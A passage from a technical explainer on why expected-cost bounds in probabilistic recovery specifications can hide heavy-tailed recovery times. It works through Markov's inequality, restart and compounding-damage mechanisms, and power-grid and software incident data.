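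The drawback of the strict order is that no saving, however large, can justify even a slightly lower probability of recovery. Plan B would still rank higher if the procedure took 15 years instead of 15 days, or if Plan A lost only one database in a billion. Few companies would accept that for booking records, though some might for medical ones.

A specification can relax the order by setting a minimum probability of recovery and a separate limit on the conditional expectation. The minimum then has to be close to the best achievable probability, because otherwise a policy can lower its conditional expectation by giving up on slow recoveries. In the original Plan A, where recovery is certain, a company held to a minimum of 0.995 could abandon half of its rebuilds, chosen by coin toss, and cut its conditional expectation from 11 days to about 6.

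## How can a finite expected cost hide very long recoveries?

The original Plan A has an expected recovery time of 11 days, yet one incident in a hundred leads to a rebuild that takes almost three years on average. A limit on expected cost restricts such cases, but much less than you would expect from its size.

### What an average guarantees

Markov's inequality gives the largest tail that an average allows. For a cost C that is never negative, and any positive amount a,

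P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a,

where E[C] is the expected cost. The proof takes one line: runs that cost a or more add at least a · P(C ≥ a) to the average, and the other runs cannot subtract anything, so a · P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C].

Plan A averages 11 days, so by Markov's inequality its chance of taking 1,000 days or more is at most 11/1,000, or 1.1%. The actual chance is 0.37%. The gap is wider for Plan B, because the inequality gives an upper bound of 50% on the chance of taking 30 days or more, although Plan B never takes more than 15.

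The expectation alone cannot give a tighter bound. A repair that took 1,000 days with probability 0.011, and otherwise no time, would average 11 days and reach the 1.1% bound exactly. More information about C can lower the bound. If every repair takes at least one day, for example, the inequality also applies to C − 1, and the bound drops to 10/999, or just over 1.0%. Knowing the variance or higher moments can lower it further.

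This is a weak guarantee for a specification. If the expected recovery time is limited to 12 days, the inequality ensures with 99% probability only that recovery takes less than 1,200 days, which is more than three years. A company that relied on Markov's inequality to ensure recovery in less than 30 days with the same probability would have to limit the expected time to 0.3 days. Plan B exceeds that limit by a factor of 50, even though it always finishes in 15 days.

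### Two plans that average 11 days

Like Plan A, a steady plan with a 1/11 chance of finishing on each day it is still running takes 11 days on average. The probability that the steady plan is unfinished after c days is (10/11)^c.

| Days c | Plan A: P(C > c) | Steady plan: P(C > c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 0.99% | 38.6% |
| 30 | 0.97% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.91% | 0.007% |
| 365 | 0.69% | below 0.000001% |

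An expected-cost bound treats Plan A and the steady plan as equal. Up to day 48, the steady plan is more likely to be unfinished. From day 49, Plan A is more likely to be unfinished, and by day 100 it is about 125 times as likely as the steady plan to be unfinished.

The averages agree because they have different sources. Plan A's is

0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 1,001 = 0.99 + 10.01 = 11,

so about 10 of the 11 days come from 1% of the incidents. The slowest 1% of repairs under the steady plan contribute only about 0.6 days.

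A slow branch adds its probability times its average length to the expected time. A 1% chance of 1,000 days adds ten days, and so does a 0.01% chance of 100,000 days, or about 274 years. A bound on the expected time limits only this product, so a branch can be arbitrarily long if it is rare enough.

The average may also describe any single run poorly. Under Plan A, the probability of recovering in exactly 11 days is about 1 in 100,000. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a model of a drone's energy use from take-off to landing. The expected use is 7.51 units, but flights rarely use that amount because the distribution has separate peaks on either side of it.

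An expectation is most informative when the same situation comes up many times. An insurer that covered 10,000 incidents under Plan A would usually see an average within a day or two of 11 days. A company with 100 incidents has a 37% chance of never needing a rebuild, in which case its average would be one day. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) makes this point about plans that run only once, such as a route for a Mars rover, where the law of large numbers does not apply.

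### Why the tail of a finite model shrinks geometrically

A finite model limits how bad the tail can be. If a Markov chain has |S| states and recovery is certain from every state it can visit, then each of those states has a path to a recovered state. The shortest such path never repeats a state, so it has fewer than |S| steps, each with probability at least p_min, the chain's smallest non-zero transition probability. From any state it visits, the chain therefore recovers within the next |S| steps with probability at least p_min^|S|.

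To be unrecovered after k · |S| steps, the chain has to miss this chance k times in a row. Hence

P(recovery takes more than k · |S| steps) ≤ (1 − p_min^|S|)^k.

The right-hand side shrinks geometrically, since each further block of |S| steps multiplies it by the same factor below 1. If the cost per step is bounded, C is at most that bound times the number of steps, so the tail of the cost has a geometric bound too. Brázdil, Kiefer and Kučera (2011) derive an explicit bound from this argument in *Efficient Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with an Unbounded Counter*. For every k ≥ |S|, recovery takes at least k steps with probability at most 2 · r^k, where r = exp(−p_min^|S| / |S|).

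A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential function, so a finite chain that is certain to recover is never heavy-tailed. Heavy tails need a model with infinitely many states or unbounded step costs. If we know only that a model checker returned a finite expected cost, we can't tell whether recovery takes days or centuries.

The geometric bound can be extremely loose. Plan A has three states and a p_min of 0.001, so the argument guarantees only a one-in-a-billion chance of recovery in any three days. The resulting bound takes 5.7 million years to halve, whereas the actual tail halves every 693 days.

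The exact rate depends on the transition probabilities among the unrecovered states. *Tail distributions of cover times of once-reinforced random walks* (2025) proves that, if all these states can reach one another, the tail shrinks like λ^c, up to constant factors. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of those probabilities, and each further step eventually multiplies the chance of being unrecovered by λ. Plan A does not meet the condition, because the rebuild never leads back to the first state, but its largest eigenvalue, 0.999, still sets the rate. For the steady plan, λ is 10/11. Plan A's eigenvalue does not depend on how often a run enters the slow branch, and would still be 0.999 if only one incident in a million led to a rebuild.

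In the first hundred days, Plan A's tail falls only from 1.00% to 0.91%. A company that plans a few months ahead would see an almost flat line, and whether the line fell exponentially decades later would make no practical difference to that company.

### Limiting the expected time from every state

A stricter expected-cost bound excludes rare slow branches by limiting the expected remaining time from every state the repair can pass through, not only from the first. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) uses the underlying argument to bound how long a learning agent takes to leave certain states for good. The argument applies equally well to recovery.

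Let t be the largest expected remaining recovery time from any state. By Markov's inequality, the chance that recovery is unfinished after e · t steps (e ≈ 2.718) is at most 1/e. If it is unfinished, the same bound applies to the next e · t steps, whatever the current state. The chance that recovery is still unfinished after m such stretches is therefore at most e^(−m), which is below 1% for m = 5.

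If the expected recovery time is limited to 12 days from every state, each stretch is 33 days long after rounding up, so recovery takes at most 165 days with probability above 99%. The bound was 1,200 days when the limit applied only to the first state. Plan A fails the stricter requirement because a rebuild, once begun, takes 1,000 days on average. Checking this requirement takes no extra computation, since first-step analysis already gives the expected cost from every state.

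The drawback is that the stricter bound ignores how likely a state is, so a plan would fail it even if only one incident in a billion led to the rebuild.

### How large a quantile can become

A quantile can also be enormous. Meggendorfer proves that, in a chain that surely recovers, the number of steps that suffices with probability 1 − t is at most of the order of

log(1/t) · |S| · p_min^(−|S|).

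This follows from setting 2 · r^k equal to t in the formula of Brázdil and colleagues and solving for k. Raising the required probability from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the expression, but the number of states has a much larger effect because it appears in the exponent.

Meggendorfer calls the bound tight and gives a chain in which the exponential growth occurs. A procedure has n stages, each of which succeeds with probability p, and all n must succeed in the same attempt. Every attempt takes n + 1 steps, whether or not it succeeds, and after a failure the procedure starts over. With ten stages, a 50% chance of success at each and one step per day, an attempt lasts 11 days and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. Reaching a 99% chance of success takes 4,714 attempts, or 142 years, and adding an eleventh stage more than doubles that time.

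Every transition in this example has a probability of at least one half, so a reviewer who searches the model for suspiciously small probabilities will not find the problem. The procedure's expected time of about 11,000 days would reveal it. But if the company resorts to the procedure in only one incident in 1,000, the procedure adds 11 days to the expected recovery time.

Many models behave far better. Meggendorfer computed quantiles for six benchmark cases, including robot navigation and a wireless network protocol. In each case, a budget at most 27% above the lowest expected cost was enough with 90% probability. This is reassuring about typical runs, but it doesn't rule out very long recoveries in the other 10%, since Plan A also recovers within one day with 90% probability.

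### How slow branches imitate a power law

Under a power law, the tail is proportional to 1/c^α for some positive α, so making c ten times larger always divides the probability by the same factor. No finite chain can have such a heavy tail, but one with several slow branches of different lengths can approximate it very closely over a wide range of c.

Suppose that most incidents take one day to repair. One in 10 leads to a repair that averages 10 days, one in 100 to a repair that averages 100 days, one in 1,000 to a repair that averages 1,000 days, and one in 10,000 to a repair that averages 10,000 days. Each repair has a constant daily chance of finishing. Every slow branch adds one day to the expected time, which comes to only 4.9 days in total. The tail stays close to the power law 0.45/c for decades:

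| Days c | P(C > c) | 0.45/c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.47% | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 0.046% | 0.045% |
| 10,000 | 0.0037% | 0.0045% |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005% | 0.00045% |

At each recovery length, one branch supplies most of the probability. Almost all recoveries on the faster branches have ended by then, and the slower branches are still too rare to contribute much. Beyond 10,000 days there is no slower branch to add probability, so the tail falls sharply. A support team that passes every tenth case to a method ten times slower would produce much the same pattern.

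This takes few branches. *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials* (Bochud and Challet, 2008) works out the approximation for use in averaging financial data. Each additional exponential extends the range of good fit by a fixed factor, and for the power law 1/x² the method works best with about 1.7 exponentials per factor of ten.

Measured data often don't settle the choice either. Okada, Yamanishi and Masuda (2019), in *Long-tailed distributions of inter-event times as mixtures of exponential distributions*, found that mixtures of a few exponentials fitted the gaps between events in various kinds of human behaviour about as accurately as the best methods for fitting power laws. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, found that a power law with a cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure one for almost a dozen data sets, including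 forest fires and telephone calls.

A finite model and a heavy-tailed one can thus give similar probabilities for recoveries as long as those a company has seen, but very different probabilities for longer ones. In the finite model, the cut-off depends on the slowest branch the modeller thought to include. Leaving out the 10,000-day branch above lowers the expected recovery time only from 4.9 to 3.9 days, but lowers the probability of a recovery longer than 10,000 days from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 22 million.

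## Which processes make recovery times heavy-tailed?

Heavy tails require infinitely many states or unbounded step costs, and ordinary repairs can have either. This happens when a repair has to start over after each interruption, when damage grows until someone stops it, when nobody knows the recovery rate, and when cases pile up at a team working at full capacity. In each case, a short calculation gives the shape of the tail.

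### What the exponent determines

Suppose that for large c the tail is close to a power law, P(C > c) ≈ k/c^α, for some constant k. The exponent α decides whether the mean and the variance are finite. If C is a whole number of days, a recovery that takes five days is unfinished after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 days, so it counts five times in the sum

E[C] = P(C > 0) + P(C > 1) + P(C > 2) + …

The terms shrink like 1/c^α, so the sum is finite only if α is above 1. The average of C² is a similar sum, with the term for day c multiplied by 2c + 1. Those terms shrink like 1/c^(α − 1), so the variance is finite only if α is above 2.

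A plan fails every finite limit on expected cost if the tail exponent α is 1 or less. If α is between 1 and 2, the plan may meet the limit, but past averages estimate the true mean poorly because a few huge cases dominate them. At α = 1.5, for example, halving the typical error of an average takes about eight times as many incidents, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

Many papers report the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the exponent of the tail, as Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. A density exponent of 2.5 therefore means α = 1.5 here.

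### Starting over after each interruption

A company restores a database by copying a backup over an unreliable connection. Whenever the connection breaks, the company has to start the copy again from the beginning. Without interruptions, the copy would take time T. T varies between incidents, but it is the same for every attempt within an incident because the backup does not change.

Suppose that interruptions come at a constant rate β per hour. A copy that needs t hours then gets through without a break with probability e^(−βt), so it takes e^(βt) attempts on average. If T has an exponential distribution with rate λ, the probability of needing more than t hours is e^(−λt). The number of attempts thus grows exponentially with the length of the copy, while long copies become exponentially rarer. A copy typically needs x attempts or more if its length is at least t = ln(x)/β, and the probability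 of such a length is

e^(−λ · ln(x)/β) = x^(−λ/β).

This is a power law with exponent λ/β, although neither the copying time nor the time between interruptions has a heavy tail.

If the copy takes 2 hours on average and the connection breaks every 3 hours on average, then λ = 1/2, β = 1/3 and α = 1.5. The variance is infinite but the mean is finite, at 1/(λ − β) = 6 hours if there is no downtime between attempts. For large c, the tail is about 1.33 · (3/c)^1.5, with c in hours, so roughly one restore in 4,600 takes more than 1,000 hours. Without interruptions, the chance of exceeding even 100 hours would be about 2 in 10^22.

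*Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2018) proves that the total time is heavy-tailed whenever the task time T has no upper limit, not only for these particular distributions. The proof starts with a task of fixed length t, whose total time has an exponential tail. The rate of that tail falls towards zero as t grows. If T has no upper limit, then for any given exponential there is some chance of a task so long that the tail of its total time decays more slowly. No exponential can therefore bound the tail of the total time across all task lengths.

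The heaviness of the tail depends on how the task times compare with the gaps between interruptions. Suppose both are independent and have the same distribution. The first n attempts then all fail only if the task time is the longest of n + 1 times. Each is equally likely to be the longest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1) whatever the distribution, and the expected number of attempts is infinite. If task times follow a power law and interruptions come at a constant rate, the tail shrinks only like a power of 1/log c, slower than any power law in c.

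For exponential times, the mean is infinite exactly when the interruption rate is at least as high as the completion rate, as Sodre (2018) notes in *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing*. The company in the example would reach this threshold if its backups grew until the average copy took 3 hours.

Interruptions at fixed times can be worse. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) points out that failures may depend on the clock time rather than the time since the last restart. If a server reboots every night, a copy that needs 25 hours never finishes.

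A small Markov chain can easily leave out this mechanism. A modeller might give the copy fixed chances of finishing and of breaking off in each minute, and return it to the start after an interruption. The chain does not record the copy's length, so each restart in effect draws a new one. The chance of finishing in the next minute therefore stays the same, and the chain gives a geometric tail and a mean of about 2 hours instead of 6. To model the restarts correctly, the state must include the copy's length, which has no upper limit.

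Saving progress often enough removes the heavy tail. If the copy can resume exactly where it broke off, interruptions add only downtime, and the mean is again 2 hours. If progress is saved once an hour, a full one-hour stretch takes 1.19 hours on average, the whole copy takes about 2.3 hours, and the tail is exponential. Sodre's analysis shows that if the length of the stretch before the first save has at least as heavy a tail as the gaps between interruptions, the mean time to reach even that save is infinite.

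### Damage that compounds

A recovery can be quick on average and still have an infinite expected cost. Suppose a faulty program spreads corrupted records to other databases, so each day of the incident costs g times as much as the day before, starting at one unit. Each day, the company fails to stop the program with probability q.

The company fails at least n times with probability q^n, and by then the daily cost has reached g^n. To find the tail, set c = g^n, so that n = ln(c)/ln(g). Then

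P(daily cost reaches c) = q^(ln(c)/ln(g)) = c^(−α), with α = ln(1/q)/ln(g).

The accumulated cost C has the same exponent because the last day accounts for a fixed share of the total, about half if the cost doubles daily. Its mean is finite if q · g is below 1, and its variance is finite if q · g² is below 1.

With daily doubling, the company therefore needs a better than 50% chance of stopping the program each day for the expected cost to be finite, and a better than 75% chance for the variance to be finite. With a 60% chance, the exponent is 1.32 and the expected cost is 5 units. With a 40% chance, the exponent is 0.74 and the expected cost is infinite, although the incident lasts only 2.5 days on average and has a 0.6% chance of lasting more than ten. The company could therefore meet a limit on expected recovery time and still have an infinite expected cost, because the number of days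 has a geometric tail in both cases.

*From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) uses this mechanism to explain why power laws are so common. It shows that stopping a process at random produces a power law if the process grows exponentially on average. The growth rate can vary. If the daily factor Z varies independently from day to day but is always above 1, the exponent is the number s for which the average of Z^s equals 1/q. The paper also derives the formula ln(1/q)/ln(g) for branching processes, such as when each corrupted record corrupts a random number of others. Here g is the average number of successors, and the tail also has small, regular ripples around the power law.

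### An unknown recovery rate

In Plan A, a rebuild finishes each day with probability 0.001. Suppose instead that the company does not know this daily probability, p, and describes its uncertainty with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1) on the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats all values of p as equally plausible.

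For a known p, the rebuild is unfinished after n days with probability (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over the belief gives

P(C > n) = E[(1 − p)^n] ≈ k/n^a for large n,

where k depends on a and b. The exponent is a because only values of p up to about 1/n leave a good chance that the rebuild is still going after n days, and the belief gives those values a probability proportional to 1/n^a.

Under a uniform belief about p, the probability is exactly 1/(n + 1). The expected length of the rebuild is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, even though each value of p above 0 gives a finite expectation of 1/p. Plan A has a 1% chance of a rebuild, so its expected recovery time is also infinite.

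The tail gets lighter as a company sees more rebuilds completed. Under the usual rule for updating a Beta belief, each completed rebuild adds one to a. Each day a rebuild remains unfinished adds one to b, which does not raise the tail exponent. A company that starts from the uniform belief therefore needs to see one completed rebuild before its expected recovery time is finite, and two before the variance is.

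Even when the mean is finite, an expected-cost bound can fail to reflect the remaining uncertainty about p. Suppose the company has seen a single rebuild, which took 1,000 days. Its belief is now Beta(2, 1000), and the expected length of the next rebuild is 1,001 days, almost the same as with a known p of 0.001. But the probability that the rebuild takes more than 10,000 days is 0.83%, about 180 times the 0.0045% for the known p.

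The same calculation applies if p is known for each incident but varies between incidents. For example, if a copy of length T must start over after each interruption, each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−βT). If T is exponentially distributed, this probability has a Beta(λ/β, 1) distribution, which again gives the exponent λ/β.

An insurer, though, needs to know whether p varies between incidents or is the same everywhere but unknown. If it varies independently, slow and fast recoveries partly offset each other in a large portfolio. If it is the same everywhere, a low value slows every recovery at once, and taking on more incidents does not reduce that risk.

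### Backlogs near full capacity

After an outage, a support team has to work through a backlog of cases while new ones keep arriving. If cases arrive on average as fast as the team can close them, the next event is equally likely to be an arrival or a closure, so the backlog goes up or down by one with probability 1/2 each. With each event counted as one step, the backlog follows a simple random walk, and the recovery ends when it first reaches zero.

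Starting from a single open case, the chance that the backlog reaches some height h before it clears is 1/h. The game is fair, so the average backlog when the walk first hits 0 or h must still be 1, which requires a probability of 1/h for h. In c steps, a random walk typically moves a distance of about √c. To be still open after c steps, the backlog usually has to climb to about √c before clearing, so the probability is of the order of 1/√c. The exact calculation gives

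P(C > c) ≈ √(2/(πc)).

About 8% of such backlogs are still open after 100 steps, 0.8% after 10,000 and 0.08% after a million. The tail exponent is 1/2, consistent with the density exponent of 3/2 that Newman gives for the return time of a random walk. The expected clearing time is infinite, even for a backlog of one case.

Spare capacity makes the mean finite. If 51% of events are closures and 49% are arrivals, the backlog falls by an average of 0.02 cases per step, and a single case takes an average of 50 steps to clear. The tail still resembles 1/√c at first, and exponential decline becomes dominant only on a scale of about 5,000 steps. Halving the spare capacity doubles the mean but quadruples the 5,000-step scale, so a team that looks only at its average clearing time will underestimate the effect on the longest recoveries.

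This assumes all cases are about equally large. In queueing theory, the time to clear a backlog is a first-passage time, the time at which a random process first reaches a given level. *Asymptotics for first-passage times of Lévy processes and random walks* (2007) studies the tail of this time for both light-tailed and heavy-tailed job sizes. If job sizes are heavy-tailed, spare capacity cannot make the clearing time light-tailed, because one very large job can keep the queue busy for a long time.

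In computer systems, the backlog can also create new arrivals. When a server responds slowly, clients resend their requests, which adds load and slows the server further. The overload can persist after its original cause has gone, and *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such retry storms as a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a model where a client resends each pending request every four steps.

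In the random walk, retries make arrivals more likely as the backlog grows, so above some height the backlog rises on average instead of falling. With an unlimited queue, the backlog might never clear, and the expected recovery time would be infinite. With a limited queue, the tail is geometric again, but recovery may take an extremely long time. The 2025 paper uses continuous-time Markov chains to predict recovery times, including the effect of throttling requests or adding servers.

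### Restarting on purpose

Restarting can also shorten a tail. Someone might abandon a repair that has not finished within a time τ and begin a fresh one, repeating this until an attempt succeeds. The difference from the interrupted copy is that each attempt draws a new, independent repair time. If an attempt fails to finish within τ with probability r, then

P(C > n · τ) = r^n.

If each attempt has some chance of finishing before the restart, total repair time has a geometric tail, however heavy the tail was without restarts. When the restart interval τ is the median repair time, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the company needs two attempts on average. The mean total repair time is therefore at most twice the median, even if the mean was infinite without restarts. *On the universal properties of stochastic processes under optimally tuned Poisson restart* (2024) cites this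 bound for the best fixed interval and derives a similar one for restarts at random times.

How restarting a repair affects the mean and tail of the recovery time depends on the hazard rate, the rate at which a repair finishes given that it is still going. *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) shows that restarts at fixed intervals improve both if the hazard rate always falls, because a new attempt is then more likely to finish soon than an old one. Restarts make both worse if the hazard rate always rises, and change neither if it is constant.

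When the hazard rate rises at some times and falls at others, a restart rule can lower the mean yet make extreme times far more likely. In one of Eliazar and Reuveni's examples, a first server finishes tasks at a constant rate, here one per hour. A task still open after an hour goes to a second server, which starts it over with a hazard rate that begins at zero and rises by 0.5 per hour. The mean completion time is 1.28 hours. If a rule restarts the task at the first server before the hour is up, the task never reaches the second server, and the mean falls to 1 hour. But the probability of taking more than 10 hours rises from 6 in 10 billion to 1 in 22,000, because slow tasks no longer benefit from the second server's rising hazard rate.

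The same restart rule can also raise the mean while making extreme times rarer. Suppose the first server completes only half a task per hour on average, and tasks still open after an hour have a power-law tail with exponent 2. The rule then raises the mean from 1.39 hours to 2, but cuts the chance of exceeding 100 hours from 6 in 100,000 to about 2 in 10^22. In both examples, a company that chose its restart rule by the mean alone would pick the wrong rule for avoiding extremes.

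Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, prove that restarts are useful for every algorithm with a long-tailed running time. They study randomised search programs for logical formulas, which can easily restart from a new random starting point. Repairs often have no new starting point to try. Copying the same backup again takes as long as it did the first time, and if a rebuild is slow because the records are hard to find, restarting it does not make them easier to find. A hazard rate that falls only because we grow more pessimistic about p is therefore no reason to restart, unless the new attempt uses a different method.

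A server can restart recovery from a backlog by dropping requests to reset the queue. *Distributional and Extremal Behaviour of Brownian Motion with Exponential Resetting* (2026) cites the corresponding result for a diffusing particle, whose infinite mean time to reach a target becomes finite if it is occasionally reset to its starting point. However, if the dropped requests are customers' requests, a specification may count them as a further harm, in which case the reset has not brought recovery any closer.

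### The objection that real times are bounded

Every actual repair ends eventually, because backups have a maximum size, corrupted records run out, and companies close. Cutting off the tail of a distribution with an infinite mean makes the mean finite, but its value may then depend mainly on where the cut-off is.

Take a recovery time with P(C > c) = 1/c^α from one day onwards, and stop the clock at a cut-off L. The mean number of days is then:

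| Cut-off L, in days | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 10.2 | 2.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 14.8 | 2.998 |

When the exponent α is 1.5, the cut-off L barely affects the mean but still determines the variance. When α is 0.5, a cut-off 100 times larger makes the mean about ten times larger. A verifier would report a precise figure in every case, but the figures in the α = 0.5 column mostly reflect the modeller's choice of L.

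The spreading corruption behaves in the same way. With daily doubling and a 40% chance of stopping it each day, the expected cost is about 41 units if the daily cost levels off at around 1,000, and about 283 units if it levels off at around a million. The company can estimate its expected cost only if it knows how far the damage could spread. When the recovery rate is unknown, the expected length of a rebuild is less sensitive to the assumed limit. It is about 14 days if the company replaces its uniform belief about p with one that rules out values below one in a million, and about 28 days if it rules out only values below one in a trillion.

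A cut-off may also lie too far out to matter in practice. In *Distribution of the Number of Retransmissions of Bounded Documents*, Jelenković and Skiani (2012) find that when a task with maximum length b restarts after each interruption, the number of attempts follows a power law at first and has an exponential tail only later. The change begins when the number of attempts is comparable to 1/P(A > b), where A is the time between interruptions.

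For the backup that takes 2 hours on average over a connection that breaks every 3 hours, suppose no copy can take more than 24 hours. This limit excludes only about 6 copies in a million, and the power law still continues for about 3,000 attempts, or roughly a year. With a 12-hour limit, it would continue for only about 55 attempts, or a week. Splitting a backup into smaller parts that the company can copy separately is therefore much more effective than relying on its finite size.

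Some cut-offs do not shorten the recovery. If the company gives up after ten years, timing stops, but the database has not reached a recovered state, so C is still infinite unless the specification assigns it a finite value for giving up.

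## What do records of real recoveries show about the tail?

Power grids have some of the most detailed records of recovery, because utilities log to the minute when a line fails and when it returns. In these records, very long repairs are much more common than an exponential tail would allow. It is harder to tell whether the tail is a power law or lognormal. (A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm has a normal distribution.)

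Whether recoveries have a lognormal or a power-law tail can decide whether an expected-cost bound is possible. A lognormal tail is heavy, but it eventually falls faster than any power law, so its mean and variance are always finite. A power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean. The two can look almost the same over the range of recoveries observed so far.

### Fourteen years of power-line repairs

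Kancherla and Dobson (2018), in *Heavy-tailed Transmission Line Restoration Times Observed in Utility Data*, studied 5,594 unplanned line outages at the Bonneville Power Administration, a US utility, from 1999 to 2012. The longer outages follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.84. Exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions did not fit at all. A lognormal distribution came closer, but the real tail was a little heavier, and a goodness-of-fit test did not support the lognormal fit.

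With such a tail, the longer a repair has already taken, the less likely it is to finish soon. A line that has been out for a day has a 3.4% chance of returning within the next hour, and after ten days the chance is 0.35%. In Plan A, by contrast, an unfinished rebuild has the same chance of finishing each day.

The average outage lasted 907 minutes, or about 15 hours. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval would put the true mean between 684 and 1,130 minutes, but it relies on averages being roughly normal. Kancherla and Dobson used a resampling method suited to heavy tails instead, and got an interval from 191 to 1,625 minutes. Even 14 years of data therefore leave the mean uncertain by a factor of about eight, and the averages for single years varied widely. If the power law continued for ever, the mean would be infinite. (Kancherla and Dobson call it large but finite, which is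 a slip.)

In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) found an exponent of 0.85 for line outages at the same utility. Their exponents for generator outages in Europe and North America range from 0.83 to 1.15, on both sides of the threshold for a finite mean. For lines between some pairs of European grid regions, the exponents are between 0 and 0.25. An exponent of 0 would mean that the tail never falls, so these fits can only hold over a limited range. The fitting method finds the point where a power law starts to fit well, but it doesn't compare the power law with a lognormal.

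Generator outages seem to come in two kinds. Outages shorter and longer than 24 hours have different exponents, which Hartmann and colleagues attribute to the type of repair. Staff can correct most random faults within hours, but major faults often need specialised equipment or people who are not on site. The two kinds resemble the two branches of Plan A, except that the long branch here has a heavy tail.

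### Power law or lognormal?

*Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) compares several distributions for restoration times. The data rule out an exponential but do not distinguish between a power law and a lognormal. A power law with a cut-off fits slightly better than a pure one, though the evidence for it is weak.

One reason the comparison is difficult may be that the records mix events of different sizes. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*, analysed local power networks at four US utilities, with 6 to 11 years of data each. They grouped outages that overlapped in time into events and measured the time from the first restoration to the last. Beyond about five to seven hours, the tails of these times resemble power laws with exponents between 1.58 and 1.90.

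In their detailed model, however, the duration of events with a given number of outages is lognormal, and its median grows with the number of outages. At the first utility, the median is 68 minutes for two outages, 7 hours for ten and 42 hours for a hundred. Mixing events of all sizes produces the heavy tail without any power law in the model, just as a few slow branches can imitate a power law. If event size has an upper limit, durations in this model have a finite mean and variance, whereas the fitted power law has an infinite variance.

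The model is also more useful in an emergency, because a utility soon knows how many outages it faces and can forecast the duration from that number.

The tail also depends on what counts as recovered. At three of the four utilities, the time until the first restoration has a much lighter tail, with exponents between 2.76 and 4.40. Most of the very long delays come after the first restoration, probably because crews make the easy repairs first. A specification that counted an event as over once the first repair succeeded would leave out those delays.

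### Lost customer time has a heavier tail

Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, measured the customer minutes lost in each blackout, divided by the number of customers the utility serves, because duration alone does not show how many people a blackout affects. In 6 to 17 years of data from five US utilities, they found tail exponents from 0.71 to 1.44. A power law passed their goodness-of-fit test at three utilities and a lognormal passed at four, but a direct comparison did not show which fit better.

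Three of these utilities serve parts of Massachusetts and also appear in the study of durations:

| Area | Exponent, restoration time | Exponent, customer minutes | Years of data needed, power law | Years of data needed, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North central Massachusetts | 1.58 | 0.71 | 990 | 700 |
| Western Massachusetts | 1.89 | 1.07 | 1,900 | 130 |
| Mainly Suffolk County | 1.90 | 1.44 | 450 | 20 |

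The exponents for customer minutes are lower because events that last longer also tend to involve more outages. In north central Massachusetts, a power law would give a finite expected restoration time but infinite expected customer minutes lost. A recovery bound that limits only time could then be met even though no finite bound on the harm to customers would hold.

The last two columns give the years of records a utility would need to estimate its average annual loss from large events with a standard error of 10%. The calculation treats the worst possible blackout as equivalent to every customer losing power for a month, which makes the mean finite under both distributions. The records for these areas cover only 10 or 11 years. Suffolk County would need 20 years of records under a lognormal and 450 under a power law, and the data are not sufficient to determine which distribution is right.

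The exponent is much easier to estimate than the mean, because the estimate uses an average of the losses' logarithms, which a single huge loss barely changes. About 200 large events give a standard error of 7%, and these utilities collect that many in three to five years. A company can therefore estimate fairly well how heavy its tail is, even if it knows very little about its mean loss.

### Software incidents

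Records of software incidents also show many short recoveries and a few long ones, but the analyses of them are less conclusive. In the best-known study, *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič used simulations to test whether the mean time to recovery can reveal an improvement. The study covers 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents at three companies, according to Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022).

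The simulation splits a company's past incidents into two groups at random, shortens every incident in one group by 10%, and compares the two groups' average durations. Nash repeated it with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies in the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of incident reports. Nash reports in the talk *Rethinking Reliability* (2022) that the shortened group still had the longer average about a third of the time.

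This shows that the mean is a poor measure of progress, but not that the tail is heavy. Even if durations had an exponential distribution, a comparison of two groups of 100 incidents would point the wrong way about 23% of the time. Nash also plots the durations from several companies, all with long tails, but does not fit a distribution to them. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) states a belief that incident durations follow a power law, but acknowledges the lack of evidence and illustrates the consequences with made-up data.

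The same blog's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) analyzes 591 incidents that the internet company Cloudflare published for 2025. Most were brief, but the longest lasted about 18 days. Several fell outside the range of routine variation on a control chart. The post does not compare a power law with a lognormal either.

These durations are also a poor measure of harm. Cloudflare's 18-day incident was minor, while its longest major incident lasted about 6 days and its longest critical incident lasted 7 hours and 40 minutes. Nash found no meaningful correlation between duration and severity in the VOID data. One company kept an incident open for 116 hours because of an update to some logs that did not worry the team much. Start and end times are also often uncertain, because someone has to decide when an incident began and when to call it resolved. A status page's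 "resolved" label is useful for a safety specification only if it matches the specification's definition of a recovered state.

### How unfinished recoveries distort the record

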